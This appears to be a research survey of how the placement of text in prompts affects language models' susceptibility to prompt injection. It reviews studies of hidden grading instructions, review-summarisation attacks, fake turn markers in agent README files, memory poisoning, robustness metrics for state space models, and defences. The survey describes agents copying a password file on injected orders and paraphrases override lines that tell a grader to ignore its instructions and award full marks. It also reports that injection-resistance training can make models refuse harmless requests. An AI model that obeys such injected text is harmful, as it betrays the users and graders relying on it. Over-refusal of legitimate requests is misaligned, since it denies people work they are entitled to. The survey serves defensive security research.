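The position of text in a prompt can change a model's answers even when every word is harmless. Cobbina and Zhou tested ten open models with a block of five worked examples placed at the start or end of the system prompt, or at the start or end of the user's message. The examples came before the question in every position except the end of the user's message, where they came after it.

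The models' average accuracy on MMLU was 34% without examples, 69% or 70% with examples anywhere before the question, and 45% with examples after it. In question-answering tasks, moving the examples from the start of the user's message to the end changed more than 30% of predictions without improving accuracy.

On MMLU, whether the examples came before or after the question mattered much more than which message contained them. This may be because a model that has just processed five solved problems continues that pattern instead of returning to the question above them.

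Harmless text placed after a question is a useful baseline for injection tests. If it can change many answers, a changed answer does not prove that a model followed a hidden instruction. Researchers have to check for the specific result the attacker wanted.

### Instructions hidden in graded papers

Automated grading gives writers a motive to hide instructions, and they control every word of the document. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested hidden instructions at the Wharton School with roughly 40,000 gradings of 72 student papers and 72 much longer research papers. The models scored each paper from 0 to 2 on five criteria, for a maximum of 10. The researchers anchored the scores towards the middle of the scale so that they had room to rise.

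Each paper had a control version with no hidden text and six versions with it. The hidden text was either one sentence telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and give full marks, or a long paragraph claiming absolute authority and demanding a perfect score on every criterion. Each text appeared at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. Every model graded every version ten times.

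The table gives the changes in score as percentage points.

| Model | Change in score | Effect of position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost none | Very small rise with the long text at the end |
| GPT-5.2, with no or low reasoning | Small | Little |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Over 10 points in the worst cases | Long text worked at the beginning and middle of the research papers, but not at the end |
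| GPT-4o mini | Nearly 20 points on average | Largest rise with the long text at the end |

Across the three frontier models (all but GPT-4o mini), hidden text raised scores by an average of 2.6 points, or about a quarter of a mark out of ten, which is too little to matter for most grading. On average, it was most effective at the beginning, then the middle, then the end. Gemini 3 Pro probably accounts for most of this order, since position hardly affected the other two models.

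With the same papers and hidden text, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o mini were vulnerable to instructions in opposite positions, so the documents alone cannot explain the difference. Recency bias also cannot explain why Gemini's scores rose when the instruction was at the beginning of a long paper but not when it was at the end. The frontier models mentioned a hidden instruction in only 4.1% of gradings when it was in the middle and 0.1% when it was at either end. These figures do not show how often the models recognised an instruction, because a model can disregard one without mentioning it.

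Wording also mattered. The long text had more than twice the effect of the short one on the frontier models, and up to six times the effect on GPT-4o mini. The two texts differed in length, tone and detail, so the test does not show which of these made the long one more effective. Wanjura and colleagues tried only simple plain-text attacks, and more elaborate ones might work better.

Other studies of automated reviewing also found modest or model-dependent effects of placement. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), 903 papers received a rating of 8 when the instructions were on the first page, compared with 879 when they were on the last. The study suggests a primacy effect, but if both counts come from its full sample of 1,441 papers, the difference is under two percentage points and could easily be chance. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that, for Gemini-3-Flash, location had a clearer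 effect than repetition, and wording mattered most. The GPT-5 family was much more resistant.

### One source among many

Someone who posts a product review, unlike the author of a paper, has little control over where the text appears in the prompt when a language model summarises dozens of reviews together. *ObliInjection* (Wang, Jia and Gong, 2025) studies attacks in this situation, which also arises when a model summarises news from several outlets, answers a question from retrieved passages or chooses among tools described by different developers. Each source supplies one segment, and the application decides the order.

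The attacker in their study controls a single segment. They know the general task, such as summarising reviews, but not the exact instruction, the number of segments or their order, and they do not need to see the other segments. If the target is an open model, the attacker has full access to its weights. If it is closed, they prepare the text on several open models and rely on it working on the target too. This attacker controls less of the input than the author of a graded paper does, but has much more technical knowledge.

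If an attack works only when the hostile segment comes last, it would succeed in one attempt out of six with six segments in random order, and in one out of 100 with 100 segments. Some applications sort reviews by date, so an attacker could post late to come last, but would keep that position only until someone else posted a review. The attacker could also lose it if the service shuffled the segments.

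Wang, Jia and Gong wrote text meant to work whatever the order of the prompt's segments, and tested it on three datasets and twelve models. Prompts had 6 to 100 segments, and altering just one succeeded nearly 100% of the time in most settings. Two earlier attacks did far worse. With one review out of 100 altered and Llama-4-17B as the target, Neural Exec produced the attacker's verdict on the product in 7.0% of attempts and JudgeDeceiver in 0.2%.

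Wang, Jia and Gong say that earlier attacks fail because they ignore the uncertain order of the segments. Many assume that the hostile text comes last, so ordinary segments after it weaken their effect. An attack that worked only in the last seven of 100 places would succeed 7% of the time, which matches Neural Exec's result, but confirming this explanation would require the success rate in each place. Neural Exec was designed for retrieved passages and JudgeDeceiver for models that compare answers, so the change of task may also have lowered their rates.

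Uncertainty about the segment order therefore protects against some attacks, but not against an attacker who can prepare text for many possible orders. Text prepared this way also remained highly effective against closed models such as GPT-4o. An attacker who supplies most of the segments may not need this preparation. Some earlier attacks on retrieval systems ignored order and still succeeded because most of the retrieved passages were hostile.

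### The preference for the nearest instruction

Knowing the order of two instructions may not be enough to predict which one a model will follow. *Separator Injection Attack* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) measured this by giving models two ordinary tasks in one prompt and running each pair in both orders, so that a preference for one task would not be mistaken for a preference for a position.

The position bias index compares how often a model follows the first instruction with how often it follows the second, averaged over both orders of the instructions. It ranges from 1, for a model that always follows only the first, to −1, for one that always follows only the second. A model that always follows both scores 0.

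The four models were Llama 2, Vicuna, Llama 3 and Qwen2, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When only a line break separated the tasks, the average index was 0.252, a mild preference for the first. When the researchers also inserted a marker that opens a new user turn, the average fell to −0.909, an almost complete preference for the instruction nearest the answer. On one set of task pairs, Llama 3's index fell from 0.929 to −0.999.

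The tasks and their order were the same in both versions, so closeness to the end cannot by itself explain the preference. The preference probably comes from training on conversations, where a model learns to answer the user's latest message and treat earlier ones as background. The models tested are old and small by current standards, and newer ones may show a weaker preference. Still, the result suggests that placing an injected instruction at the end of a document will help the attack more if the model mistakes the instruction for a new message.

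### Tests on newer models and agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools, for example to open files or send messages. Hostile text has one position within the file or message that contains it and another within the full sequence of what the agent reads. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Where You Inject Matters*. They kept the hostile text the same and counted only runs in which the agent read it, so that unopened files would not lower the success rate.

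*Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a similar test on the README files of ten software projects. The hostile text was either a plain instruction or one surrounded by fake turn markers to resemble part of the model's conversation format. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent complied after reading the text.

| Test | Beginning | Middle | End |
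|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, coding, GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Guo and colleagues, office workflow, GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Guo and colleagues, other tool use, GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| *Workspace Topology*, plain instruction | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| *Workspace Topology*, fake turn markers | 6% | 7% | 20% |

Guo and colleagues describe hidden instructions at the end of a file as "consistently more effective", although in coding their advantage over instructions at the beginning was only 0.4 points. The advantage was much clearer for GPT-4o. They suggest that recency explains it, because text at the end of a file is closer to the agent's next action.

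In the README test, compliance with the plain instruction fell from 8% to 2% when it was placed at the end, so closeness to the next action is not enough. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* explains that by the end of the file the agent has seen enough to interpret the instruction as part of the documentation. Fake turn markers may prevent that interpretation by making the text look like a new message. This explanation is consistent with the preference Li and colleagues measured, but the README test covered only ten projects and compliance with the plain instruction was low.

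Guo and colleagues also tested the order in which an agent reads its sources. They ran one office task with its four sources in all 24 possible orders, 1,440 runs in total. GPT-5.4 followed the hostile text in 6.8% of cases when it read that source first and 4.9% when it read it last. The margins of error overlapped, so there was no sign of recency bias across the whole task.

The type of source seemed to matter more. In coding tasks, GPT-5.4 followed instructions in README and to-do files 2.6 times as often as the same instructions in code or data files. Guo and colleagues call this a "trust region effect", though they did not measure trust inside the model. Legitimate instructions are common in documentation and rare in data files, so a model could learn this difference from ordinary text. The evidence was weaker in the 24-order test, where success rates ranged from 1.4% for Jira, an issue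 tracker, to 6.9% for Slack, a messaging service, with slightly overlapping margins of error.

In *ToolHazard* (2026), hostile text was more successful when it appeared in later fields of a tool's response, but also when the agent encountered it at an earlier step in the task. The agent has more steps left to carry out an instruction it encounters early, which may explain the second effect without primacy bias.

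Hidden instructions can also be more effective when they appear later in long documents. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested them in papers, résumés, emails and code. When Llama-3.1-8B reviewed code, it approved the attacker's change in 53% of cases with the instruction on the first line and in 87% with it on the last. With 100 test cases, that difference is too large to be chance. In papers and résumés, moving the instruction also put it in a different section, for example work experience instead of education, so the section as well as the position could explain any difference in results.

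Models can also be vulnerable to instructions placed in the middle of a prompt. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes attempts to use a document to plant false entries in an assistant's long-term memory while a defence against injection was switched on. For Kimi-K2.6, one measure of success was 6% when the hostile text came before the document, 61% when it was a quarter of the way through, and 58% when it was halfway through. The corresponding rates for GPT-5.5 were 3%, 8% and 8%. Hostile text may be easier to recognise as foreign when it comes before the document than when it is inside, so these results don't necessarily show a bias towards the middle.

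In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) found no single position where every safety-trained transformer they tested was weakest, so testing only one position can overstate a model's robustness.

Some newer models resisted Guo and colleagues' fixed text almost completely. In each of the three kinds of task, GPT-5.6 followed it in at most 0.6% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in at most 2.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 in at most 1.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, also a recent model, followed it in 67.0% of coding cases, 65.3% of office cases and 19.3% of other tool-use cases.

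A model that resists one hostile text may still follow another. Guo and colleagues trained a program to write more effective hostile text, using only GPT-4o as the target. Its output succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 10 of 30 test cases, while three standard texts in the same places never succeeded. In *LongPIBench*, a message that claimed to come from someone in authority succeeded against GPT-5.6 in 61% of cases on average across the four kinds of document, compared with 8% without an attack.

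The gap between 0.6% and 61% for GPT-5.6 probably has several causes. Guo and colleagues tried to make agents take unrelated and often plainly harmful actions, such as copying a password file. Most attacks in *LongPIBench* tried to change the result of the task the model was already doing, such as by raising a paper's rating, which is harder to recognise as an attack. *LongPIBench* also put the document in the user's message when testing GPT models, so the model had some reason to treat its contents as coming from the user.

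### Positional bias and general instruction-following

The clearest test of positional bias is to move identical text while keeping its source and format the same. The opposite patterns in Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o mini came from tests of this kind, as did the difference between the first and last lines of code in *LongPIBench*. The preference for the nearest instruction did too, because Li and colleagues swapped the tasks. However, the direction of that preference depended on the turn marker, so this bias appears to be part of how models learn to follow conversations.

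Even in these tests, position often explains only part of the attack's success. GPT-4o followed Guo and colleagues' text in 39.5% of cases at its least effective position, and moving the text to the end added 11.7 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B approved 13% of code changes without an attack, 53% with the instruction on the first line and 87% with it on the last. The less effective position was therefore enough to produce most of GPT-4o's compliance and slightly more than half of Llama's increase.

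Comparing attacks placed in different channels does not isolate the effect of position. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), attacks succeeded in 73.2% of cases when appended to the prompt and in 57.0% when embedded in a source document. The appended text came later, but it was also where a user's instructions normally appear. Guo and colleagues found a much larger difference between channels. GPT-5.4 always followed an instruction to copy the password file when it was at the end of the user's prompt, but did so in only 17% of cases when it was in a README file. Their read-order test found no clear advantage for later text, so the source of the instruction is the more likely explanation.

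Some attacks succeed because the model takes a hostile instruction for an ordinary request. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu et al., 2026) tested 185 injected tasks on 37 applications, 30 of them based on real system prompts from OpenAI's custom GPTs. With Llama 3, simple attack instructions succeeded in 39.7% of cases and complex ones in 24.6%. Attacks succeeded more often against the real applications (32.0%) than against narrow laboratory tasks (11.9%). Cui and colleagues suggest that simple instructions resemble normal user input, and that a broad application can easily treat an injected task as a second request from the user. Neither comparison depends on where the text was placed.

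*ObliInjection* reports low success rates for earlier attacks, which reflect a positional effect if those attacks failed because ordinary reviews followed the hostile one. It also reports near-perfect rates for the order-independent text, but these do not reflect a positional effect because the text succeeded wherever the application put it.

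## Measuring and comparing positional vulnerability

To measure positional vulnerability, researchers need to know how much damage a change does at each position and which positions an attacker can alter. Hostile text that succeeds at every position shows that a model is weak, but not that it has a positional bias. A model can also have a strong bias toward a region that no attacker can reach, which an attacker could not exploit. The common measures cover different parts of this information, and they can rank the same models differently.

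### What the common measures capture

The most direct measure is the accuracy a model loses when researchers corrupt one region of its input. This measure suits cases where an attacker can alter only that region. It cannot show whether the region is more vulnerable than others, because the same corruption might do as much harm elsewhere.

The gap between the accuracy losses in two regions shows the direction of a bias, but a small gap can mean either that a model is robust everywhere or that it is fragile everywhere. In the CIFAR-10 test by Wang and colleagues, noise in the first 256 pixels lowered the transformer's accuracy by 31.7 percentage points, and noise in the last 256 lowered it by 33.1. Either attack removed about two thirds of the model's accuracy above chance, so the small gap of 1.4 points reflects fragility in both regions.

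An attacker who can choose the region will pick the one where noise causes the largest loss, so the largest loss over all regions is the natural measure of that threat. The measured value depends on how many regions the researchers test. With 96 noisy pixels, the transformer lost 21.0 points at the start, 14.9 at the end and 23.3 in the middle, so testing only the two ends would have understated the threat. Wang and colleagues tested three of the image's 32 rows individually, and any of the four models may have a weaker row among the other 29.

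Targeted success rates measure an attacker's control over the model's answer, but they need a baseline. Mamba misclassified about 33% of clean images. If those errors were spread evenly across the nine wrong classes, it would label 3.6% of the other images "horse" without any attack. If a broken model always answered "horse", the targeted success rate would be 100% when the target was "horse" and zero for every other target. Averaging over all ten targets, as Wang and colleagues also did, would bring the rate down to 10%.

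Influence scores are derivatives, so they measure the effect of a very small change. If a Mamba component's entry in A is −1 and a token's step size is 0.001, raising the step size by 10% lowers the transition factor from 0.9990 to 0.9989, which hardly affects the memory. Raising the step size to 10 lowers the factor to 0.00005, which erases almost all of the component's memory. A low influence score at some position therefore does not rule out serious damage from an abnormal token there.

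Retrieval tests measure how well a model uses helpful text at each position. In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) tested Pythia, Mamba and Mamba-2 models this way, each with just under 3 billion parameters and all trained on the same texts. Each of 800 questions came with ten documents, only one of which held the answer. They moved that document through all ten positions while keeping the other nine the same. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with having the document in the middle.

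| Model | Answer document at start | Answer document at end |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | +5.2 | +7.5 |
| Mamba | −0.1 | +7.7 |
| Mamba-2 | −1.8 | +10.5 |

Only Pythia benefited from having the answer at the start, which agrees with its influence scores. Mamba and Pythia gained almost equally from having it at the end, whereas noise in the last row of a photograph lowered Mamba's score by 12 times as many points as the transformer's. This comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but a retrieval curve is still a poor guide to how much damage hostile material could do at the same position.

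Content can also change a retrieval curve. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, recall dipped in the middle of a list when every statement used the same relation, "likes". When the relations varied, recall of the middle improved, but the model still recalled the two ends best.

### The CIFAR-10 figures corrected for chance

Noise in the last 96 pixels reduced Mamba to 9.8%, about the 10% that guessing would give. Wang and colleagues report this as a drop of 85%, but the model had nothing left to lose. A better measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that the corruption removes:

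(clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − 0.1).

For Mamba with noise in the last row, this is (0.674 − 0.126) / (0.674 − 0.1), or 95%. The table gives the same calculation for each model with one noisy row of 32 pixels.

| Model | First row | Row just below the middle | Last row | Attacker picks the worse end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 3% | 28% | 95% | 95% |
| RWKV | 2% | 18% | 87% | 87% |
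| Transformer | 28% | 17% | 9% | 28% |
| H3 | 0% | 9% | 15% | 15% |

Whether Mamba or the transformer is more vulnerable depends on which positions the attacker can alter. Mamba is far more vulnerable if the attacker can choose either end of the sequence. If the attacker can alter only the start, the transformer is more vulnerable, losing 28% compared with Mamba's 3%.

The models also don't group by family in the last column. The two most vulnerable models and the least vulnerable one all carry a hidden state, and the transformer ranks between them.

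The models' ranking also depends on how many pixels are corrupted. With only the last ten pixels noisy, RWKV lost 75% of its above-chance accuracy and Mamba lost 57%, whereas Mamba lost the larger share at 32 pixels. Even with ten noisy pixels, Mamba lost more percentage points (32.6 against 28.0) because it started with higher accuracy.

Someone choosing a model to deploy may care most about the accuracy that remains. With noise in the first row, RWKV scored 46.6% and the transformer 44.7%, a gap of only 1.9 points even though RWKV had lost almost no accuracy. Relative losses are more useful for studying bias, but they can make a mediocre model look like a good choice.

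### Models with little to lose

A weak model can appear stable because an attack cannot make it much worse. Du and colleagues measured how much further accuracy fell when attacks targeted four image patches instead of one. ViT-S had the smallest drop of any model they tested, 0.1 points, but only because attacking one patch had already reduced its accuracy to 0.1%.

The floor can be hard to calculate in a question-answering test because a model may know some answers from training. Behera and colleagues therefore measured it with prompts that left out the document containing the answer. Pythia still answered 9.1% of questions correctly and Mamba 11.5%. With only that document in the prompt, Pythia reached 64.0% and Mamba 61.5%.

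Those two limits help explain when differences between model families appear. Behera and colleagues compared transformers and state space models at five sizes. At the three larger sizes, placing the evidence early helped the transformer 5 to 7 points more than it helped the state space model. The two smallest sizes showed almost no difference, but these models were poor at the task. The smallest transformer answered only 0.9% of questions even when given just the document containing the answer.

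A test can also be too easy. When the task was to find a single planted item in about 2,000 tokens, both state space models scored 100% at every depth tested, so the test could not show whether they had any positional bias.

Pythia's clean scores on RoBench-25 were too close to the floor to show a drop. Even those scores are slightly inflated, because the benchmark replaces negative skill scores with zero, so unlucky runs don't offset lucky ones. A model that guessed independently on 480 questions would average about 0.018. Pythia's clean scores averaged 0.026 over four sets of 480 questions, which is too close to distinguish from guessing.

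Le Mercier and colleagues address the floor objection with the transformer SmolLM3, but its perfect clean scores introduce a ceiling effect. The model may have enough spare ability to answer correctly even after a phrase has weakened its memory.

Behera and colleagues' prompts can avoid both limits, because the same Pythia and Mamba models scored within three points of each other when given only the answer document. Researchers could insert the RoBench-25 phrases between that document and the question. If Mamba's accuracy then fell much further than Pythia's, neither a floor nor a ceiling effect could explain the difference.

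### Readout, prompt layout and training

Wang and colleagues put the readout directly after the last pixel, so their results combine the effect of each model's update rule with the effect of the readout's position. The place of the question has a similar role in a text prompt. Behera and colleagues normally put it after the documents. In a smaller test with 200 questions, they changed the layout and found large effects:

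- Repeating the question before and after the documents raised a state space model's advantage from early evidence from zero to 10.3 points.
- Putting the question only before the documents cut the same model's advantage from late evidence from 7.0 points to 1.0.
- A different prompt template cut the transformer's advantage from early evidence from 7.0 points to 0.5.

All three changes are larger than the 5.3-point difference between Pythia and Mamba in the main test. A study that uses only one layout may therefore attribute a difference to architecture when another layout would remove it.

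Training is harder to hold constant. Wang and colleagues' four models had the same training settings, yet clean accuracy ranged from 47% to 67%, perhaps because the settings suited some architectures better than others. Malik and colleagues found that the ranking of vision models trained on adversarial examples depended on the data. State space models did best on high-resolution images, while ViT did better on small ones such as those in CIFAR-10.

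Behera and colleagues compared two Mamba models of the same design, trained on different general collections of text. Overall accuracy differed between the models, but the advantage of early evidence differed by only 0.7 points (95% confidence interval −3.0 to 1.6). This does not contradict the retriever experiments, where training data determined the direction of the bias, because those researchers deliberately skewed the position of the answers.

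### The kind of corruption

Models can rank differently in vulnerability depending on whether they are tested with random noise, missing data or optimised changes. In Du and colleagues' test on images with common distortions such as blur and fog, the transformer DeiT-B had nearly the same error score as VMamba-B (36.7 and 35.7). When the attacker optimised a single patch, DeiT-B classified 25.4% of images correctly and VMamba-B 59.7%.

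Two models can swap ranks as the same type of corruption becomes more severe. Malik and colleagues removed random 8-by-8 patches from images. With 10% of the patches missing, ViT-B scored 94.2% and VMamba-B 90.2%. With half missing, VMamba-B led by 58.3% to 40.0%.

The choice of optimised attack also affects how vulnerable a model appears. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) tests a design in which the output of certain layers can never fall as their inputs rise. The design cut the success rate of HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace, from 63% to 19%. Universal triggers, which are token sequences optimised to work in front of any input, raised prediction error by less than 1% in every model, including the unprotected ones.

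A researcher who tried only the triggers would have found neither the weakness nor the improvement. The triggers always came at the start, so their position may be part of the reason they failed. The success rates also depend on the threshold for success, which was an increase in prediction error of more than 10%.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) tests corruptions more systematically, using small transformers trained to continue number sequences. The researchers replaced 10% to 90% of the numbers with zeros, with other numbers from the normal range, or with numbers outside it. The same comparison on CIFAR-10 would help settle whether Mamba relied mainly on the last row or whether abnormal pixels erased its memory. Only the first explanation predicts that ordinary pixels from another photograph would do as much damage as noise.

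### A one-character error in RoBench-25

Mistakes in scoring can look like vulnerabilities. Mamba-2.8B's accuracy was 0.597 with a fake spam warning, one of the seven standard phrases in RoBench-25, compared with 0.615 on clean prompts. A scoring mistake made its accuracy with the warning appear to be zero.

The error came from how the scoring program separated the answer from the prompt. The decoded output contained both, and the program cut off as many characters as the original prompt had. This works only if converting the prompt into tokens and back leaves its length unchanged. The spam warning's combination of a speaker label, a colon and exclamation marks made the decoded prompt one character shorter, so the program also cut off the first letter of the answer. All 960 answers became "rue" or "alse", and the program marked them wrong.

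Le Mercier and colleagues traced the cause of the error by changing the phrase. A harmless message with similar punctuation, which told the model to consider everything above, triggered the same error, as did a message whose only content was the word "chicken". Three instruction-tuned transformers left the same letter out of their answers.

An accuracy of zero on 960 true-or-false questions should have been a warning sign, because a model that guesses gets about half right, and a model would need to know the answers to get them all wrong. But the skill score is zero for any accuracy of 50% or less, so a scoring failure looked the same as guessing. Automated searches increase this risk because a program that looks for low scores will also find phrases that break the scoring. In the search on Mamba, 38 of the 146 phrases broke it.

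The false zero also affected other results. An earlier version of the paper gave Mamba's average fall in score as 71%, and the current version gives 62%. Restoring the phrase's true score explains most of the change. The current version still reports the correlation of −0.97 at block 29, but that figure depends on the false zero. With the phrase's true skill score, which averages 0.19 over the four prompt versions, the correlation weakens to roughly −0.49.

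### The design of a fair test

A fair version of the CIFAR-10 test would start with models that have similar size, training data and clean accuracy. If the same training settings gave unequal clean accuracy, the researchers could tune each architecture separately or compare versions saved at different points in training. They would also train each model several times, because testing one trained model on 10,000 images gives a precise result for that model but doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

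The researchers would then corrupt each of the 32 rows in turn. They could use zeros, pixels from other photographs, random noise and optimised pixels, and repeat each test with at least two readouts, such as a class token at the end and an average over all positions. Two readouts would give 32 × 4 × 2, or 256, conditions for each architecture. Training four architectures five times for each readout would produce 40 models, which is feasible for models with three layers.

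Position and content would still vary together, because the last row is always the bottom of the photograph. Training a second set of models on the pixels in reverse order would separate them. The weakness would stay at the end of the sequence if position caused it, or at the bottom of the photograph if content did.

If corruption had no effect in any of the 32 rows, 32 independent tests at the 5% level would still have an 81% chance of finding at least one "significant" loss. The Holm correction guards against such false alarms by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, the next below 0.05/31, and so on until a p-value misses its threshold.

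Choosing the worst row also exaggerates its weakness. If all 32 rows were equally weak and each measurement had an independent sampling error of half a point, the worst would look about one point weaker than it was. The researchers could avoid this by choosing the row on half of the test images and measuring its loss on the other half.

The results should include the whole curve of vulnerability by position, because the right summary depends on the attacker. If the attacker can choose the position, the relevant figure is the worst result across all positions. If the attacker's text lands at a random position, it is the average, and if the attacker can reach only one position, it is the result at that position.

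### How close published studies come

No study in the table meets all of these conditions.

| Study | Matching of models | Positions | Change to the input | Readouts or layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Same training settings, unequal clean accuracy | Start, middle and end | Noise or pasted pixels | One |
| Du and colleagues | Existing models with different designs | All 196 patches | Optimised pixels | Each model's own |
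| Malik and colleagues | Existing models with different designs | Increasing loss along a scan | Removed pixels | Each model's own |
| Le Mercier and colleagues | Mamba and Pythia, same size and training texts | Directly after the abstract | Inserted phrases | Four prompt versions |
| Behera and colleagues | Pure and hybrid Mamba-2, same size, depth and training texts | Ten | Answer document moved, nothing corrupted | Several, in a smaller test |

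Le Mercier et al. and Behera et al. both applied the Holm correction. *Mixing Matters* comes closest to a fair comparison of architectures, though it measures retrieval rather than resistance to attack.

In a comparison of pure and hybrid Mamba-2 models, each with 8 billion parameters, the hybrid's advantage from early evidence was 2.7 points, which was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the pure model's was 0.8 points, which was not. Testing each advantage only against zero could lead one to overstate the difference between the models, which was 1.9 points with a confidence interval from −0.6 to 4.4. The test therefore did not establish that attention layers create primacy bias. The hybrid's advantage from late evidence was 2.8 points smaller than the pure model's. The confidence interval for that difference just excluded zero, but the difference was not significant after the Holm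 correction.

Behera and colleagues call their results exploratory and have reserved 1,855 questions for later confirmation. A small change would let the same design test attacks. The answer document would stay in place while a hostile document moved through the other nine positions, with a harmless document of the same length as the control. Running this experiment on the two 8-billion-parameter models would test whether attention layers make a model less vulnerable to hostile text near the end of its input.

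## Defences and how well they have been tested

In a convincing test of a defence, researchers run the attack it is meant to stop, place the altered text where it does the most harm, and assume the attacker knows about the defence. Few published tests meet all three conditions. Some defences come from researchers who mainly wanted better recall, so their results give little evidence about whether the model is harder to exploit.

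### Polarized transition factors

Wang and colleagues propose polarization, a change to the update rule meant to counter both the decay of old content and over-smoothing. They fix one transition factor in the state at 1 and another at 0, and let the model learn the rest. The component with a factor of 1 holds the sum of everything the layer has written to it, so its old content does not decay. The component with a factor of 0 holds only the current token's contribution.

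In the ten-word review, where the model kept half of its state at each word, the last word had 512 times the weight of the first. A component with a factor of 1 that adds each word at equal strength gives all ten the same weight. The decay theorem then no longer applies, because its rate, log(1/A_max), is zero when A_max is 1. When A_min is 0, the over-smoothing multiplier 1 − A_min^(T−1) equals 1, so the over-smoothing theorem no longer implies any smoothing.

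Wang and colleagues tested polarization on associative recall, where a model must return the value paired with a given key. The table gives the percentage of values recalled. The average also includes a test with 128 key-value pairs.

| Fixed factors | Layers | 64 pairs | 256 pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 98.4 | 36.0 | 72.1 |
| None | 4 | 99.2 | 33.5 | 71.6 |
| 1 only | 2 | 99.8 | 56.4 | 83.6 |
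| 0 only | 2 | 98.4 | 36.6 | 72.1 |
| 0 only | 4 | 99.7 | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| Both | 2 | 99.2 | 54.7 | 83.2 |
| Both | 4 | 99.9 | 81.6 | 93.4 |

In four-layer models, polarization raised average recall from 71.61% to 93.43%, mostly through gains on the longest lists. The factor of 0 made no difference in two-layer models but added almost ten points in four-layer ones, as expected if it counters a problem that grows with depth.

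Better recall does not establish better security. Wang and colleagues' noise tests used models without polarized components, so they cannot show whether a polarized Mamba would survive noise in the last row of an image. The mechanism suggests both an improvement and a new weakness. A token with a very large step size can erase almost all of an ordinary component, but no phrase can erase a component whose factor is fixed at 1. However, the large step size also increases what the token writes, and a component that never forgets keeps the attacker's contribution too, so an attacker could swamp the earlier content instead of erasing it.

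Very long inputs may also cause problems. Wang and colleagues note that factors below 1 help keep the state stable, whereas a plain sum can keep growing. Mamba-2 already handled long texts badly when its hidden state moved outside the range that occurred in training, and a plain sum could make this more likely.

Das and Zhu's 2026 follow-up also supports polarization with associative-recall experiments. An earlier remedy from Srivastava and colleagues, Adaptive Jumping Knowledge, combines representations from different layers and improved Mamba's results on public benchmarks. These results concern memory and general performance, so the evidence for either method as a defence is still indirect. Complex-valued transition factors, which some older models use, do not avoid decay or smoothing, because Wang and colleagues' results on both extend to them.

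Repeating the CIFAR-10 noise test on polarized models would take little effort and help show whether noise mainly erases the state or mainly swamps it. Polarization should restore much of the lost accuracy in the first case but help little in the second.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, researchers alter each batch of training examples to increase the model's error, then train the model on the altered versions. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on five designs, including S4, Mamba and Mega, which combines a simple state space layer with attention. As in Wang and colleagues' test, the models processed CIFAR-10 images as sequences of 1,024 pixels. The attacker could change every colour value by up to about 3% of its range.

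The table covers two training methods. PGD-AT trains the model on images altered by a ten-step gradient attack. TRADES also penalises differences between the model's outputs for the clean and altered versions of an image. The test is AutoAttack, a set of four stronger attacks.

| Model | Ordinary training, clean | PGD-AT, clean | PGD-AT, AutoAttack | TRADES, clean | TRADES, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
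| S4 | 78.8% | 64.7% | 30.9% | 63.9% | 30.6% |
| Mamba | 72.6% | 58.7% | 33.1% | 60.9% | 29.9% |
| Mega | 79.1% | 72.5% | 25.8% | 71.0% | 37.5% |

After ordinary training, all five models scored below 1% under AutoAttack. Adversarial training therefore helped a great deal, though it lowered clean accuracy by roughly 6 to 15 points for the models in the table. Mamba's selection mechanism gave it no clear advantage over S4.

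Qi and colleagues conclude that only attention substantially improved both clean accuracy and robustness. This holds for TRADES, but with PGD-AT, Mega had the lowest AutoAttack score of the five models. Mega also overfitted to the attacked training images. Its accuracy under the ten-step attack fell from a peak of 40.5% during PGD-AT training to 30.7% at the end. Qi and colleagues then designed a simpler mechanism, adaptive scaling, which adjusts the size of the state space layer's output. They report that it performed nearly as well as attention without the overfitting.

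Testing a defence against only one attack can overstate its robustness. After PGD-AT on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, S4 classified 99.9% of images correctly under the ten-step attack, but only 53.3% of clean images and 0.3% under AutoAttack. The model had overfitted to the ten-step attack.

These attacks change every pixel slightly, whereas region corruption changes a few pixels completely, so the study does not show whether adversarial training reduces recency bias. A more direct approach would be to add noise to randomly chosen rows during training. This is promising because training dense retrievers on an even mixture of answer positions reduced their positional bias, although a state space model would also have to learn slower decay.

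More recent work trains language models to resist injected instructions. A 2026 study by Shawn Li and colleagues found that such training often teaches models to react to surface features of a text, so they refuse harmless requests that resemble attacks (discussed in Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, *CLASP*, 2026).

### Warnings and reminders in the prompt

Defenders can change the prompt without access to the model's weights. RoBench-25 includes two optional instructions: a warning at the beginning to disregard any order to forget, and a reminder just before the questions to concentrate on the target abstract. The warning comes before the hostile phrase, so the phrase could overwrite it along with the abstract. The reminder comes after the phrase, close to the readout position.

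The table gives Mamba-2.8B's skill scores from the current version of the paper by Le Mercier and colleagues. The scores under attack are averages over the seven standard phrases.

| Added instructions | Clean score | Score under attack | Accuracy points lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.091 | 7.6 |
| Reminder | 0.275 | 0.165 | 5.5 |
| Warning | 0.192 | 0.120 | 3.6 |
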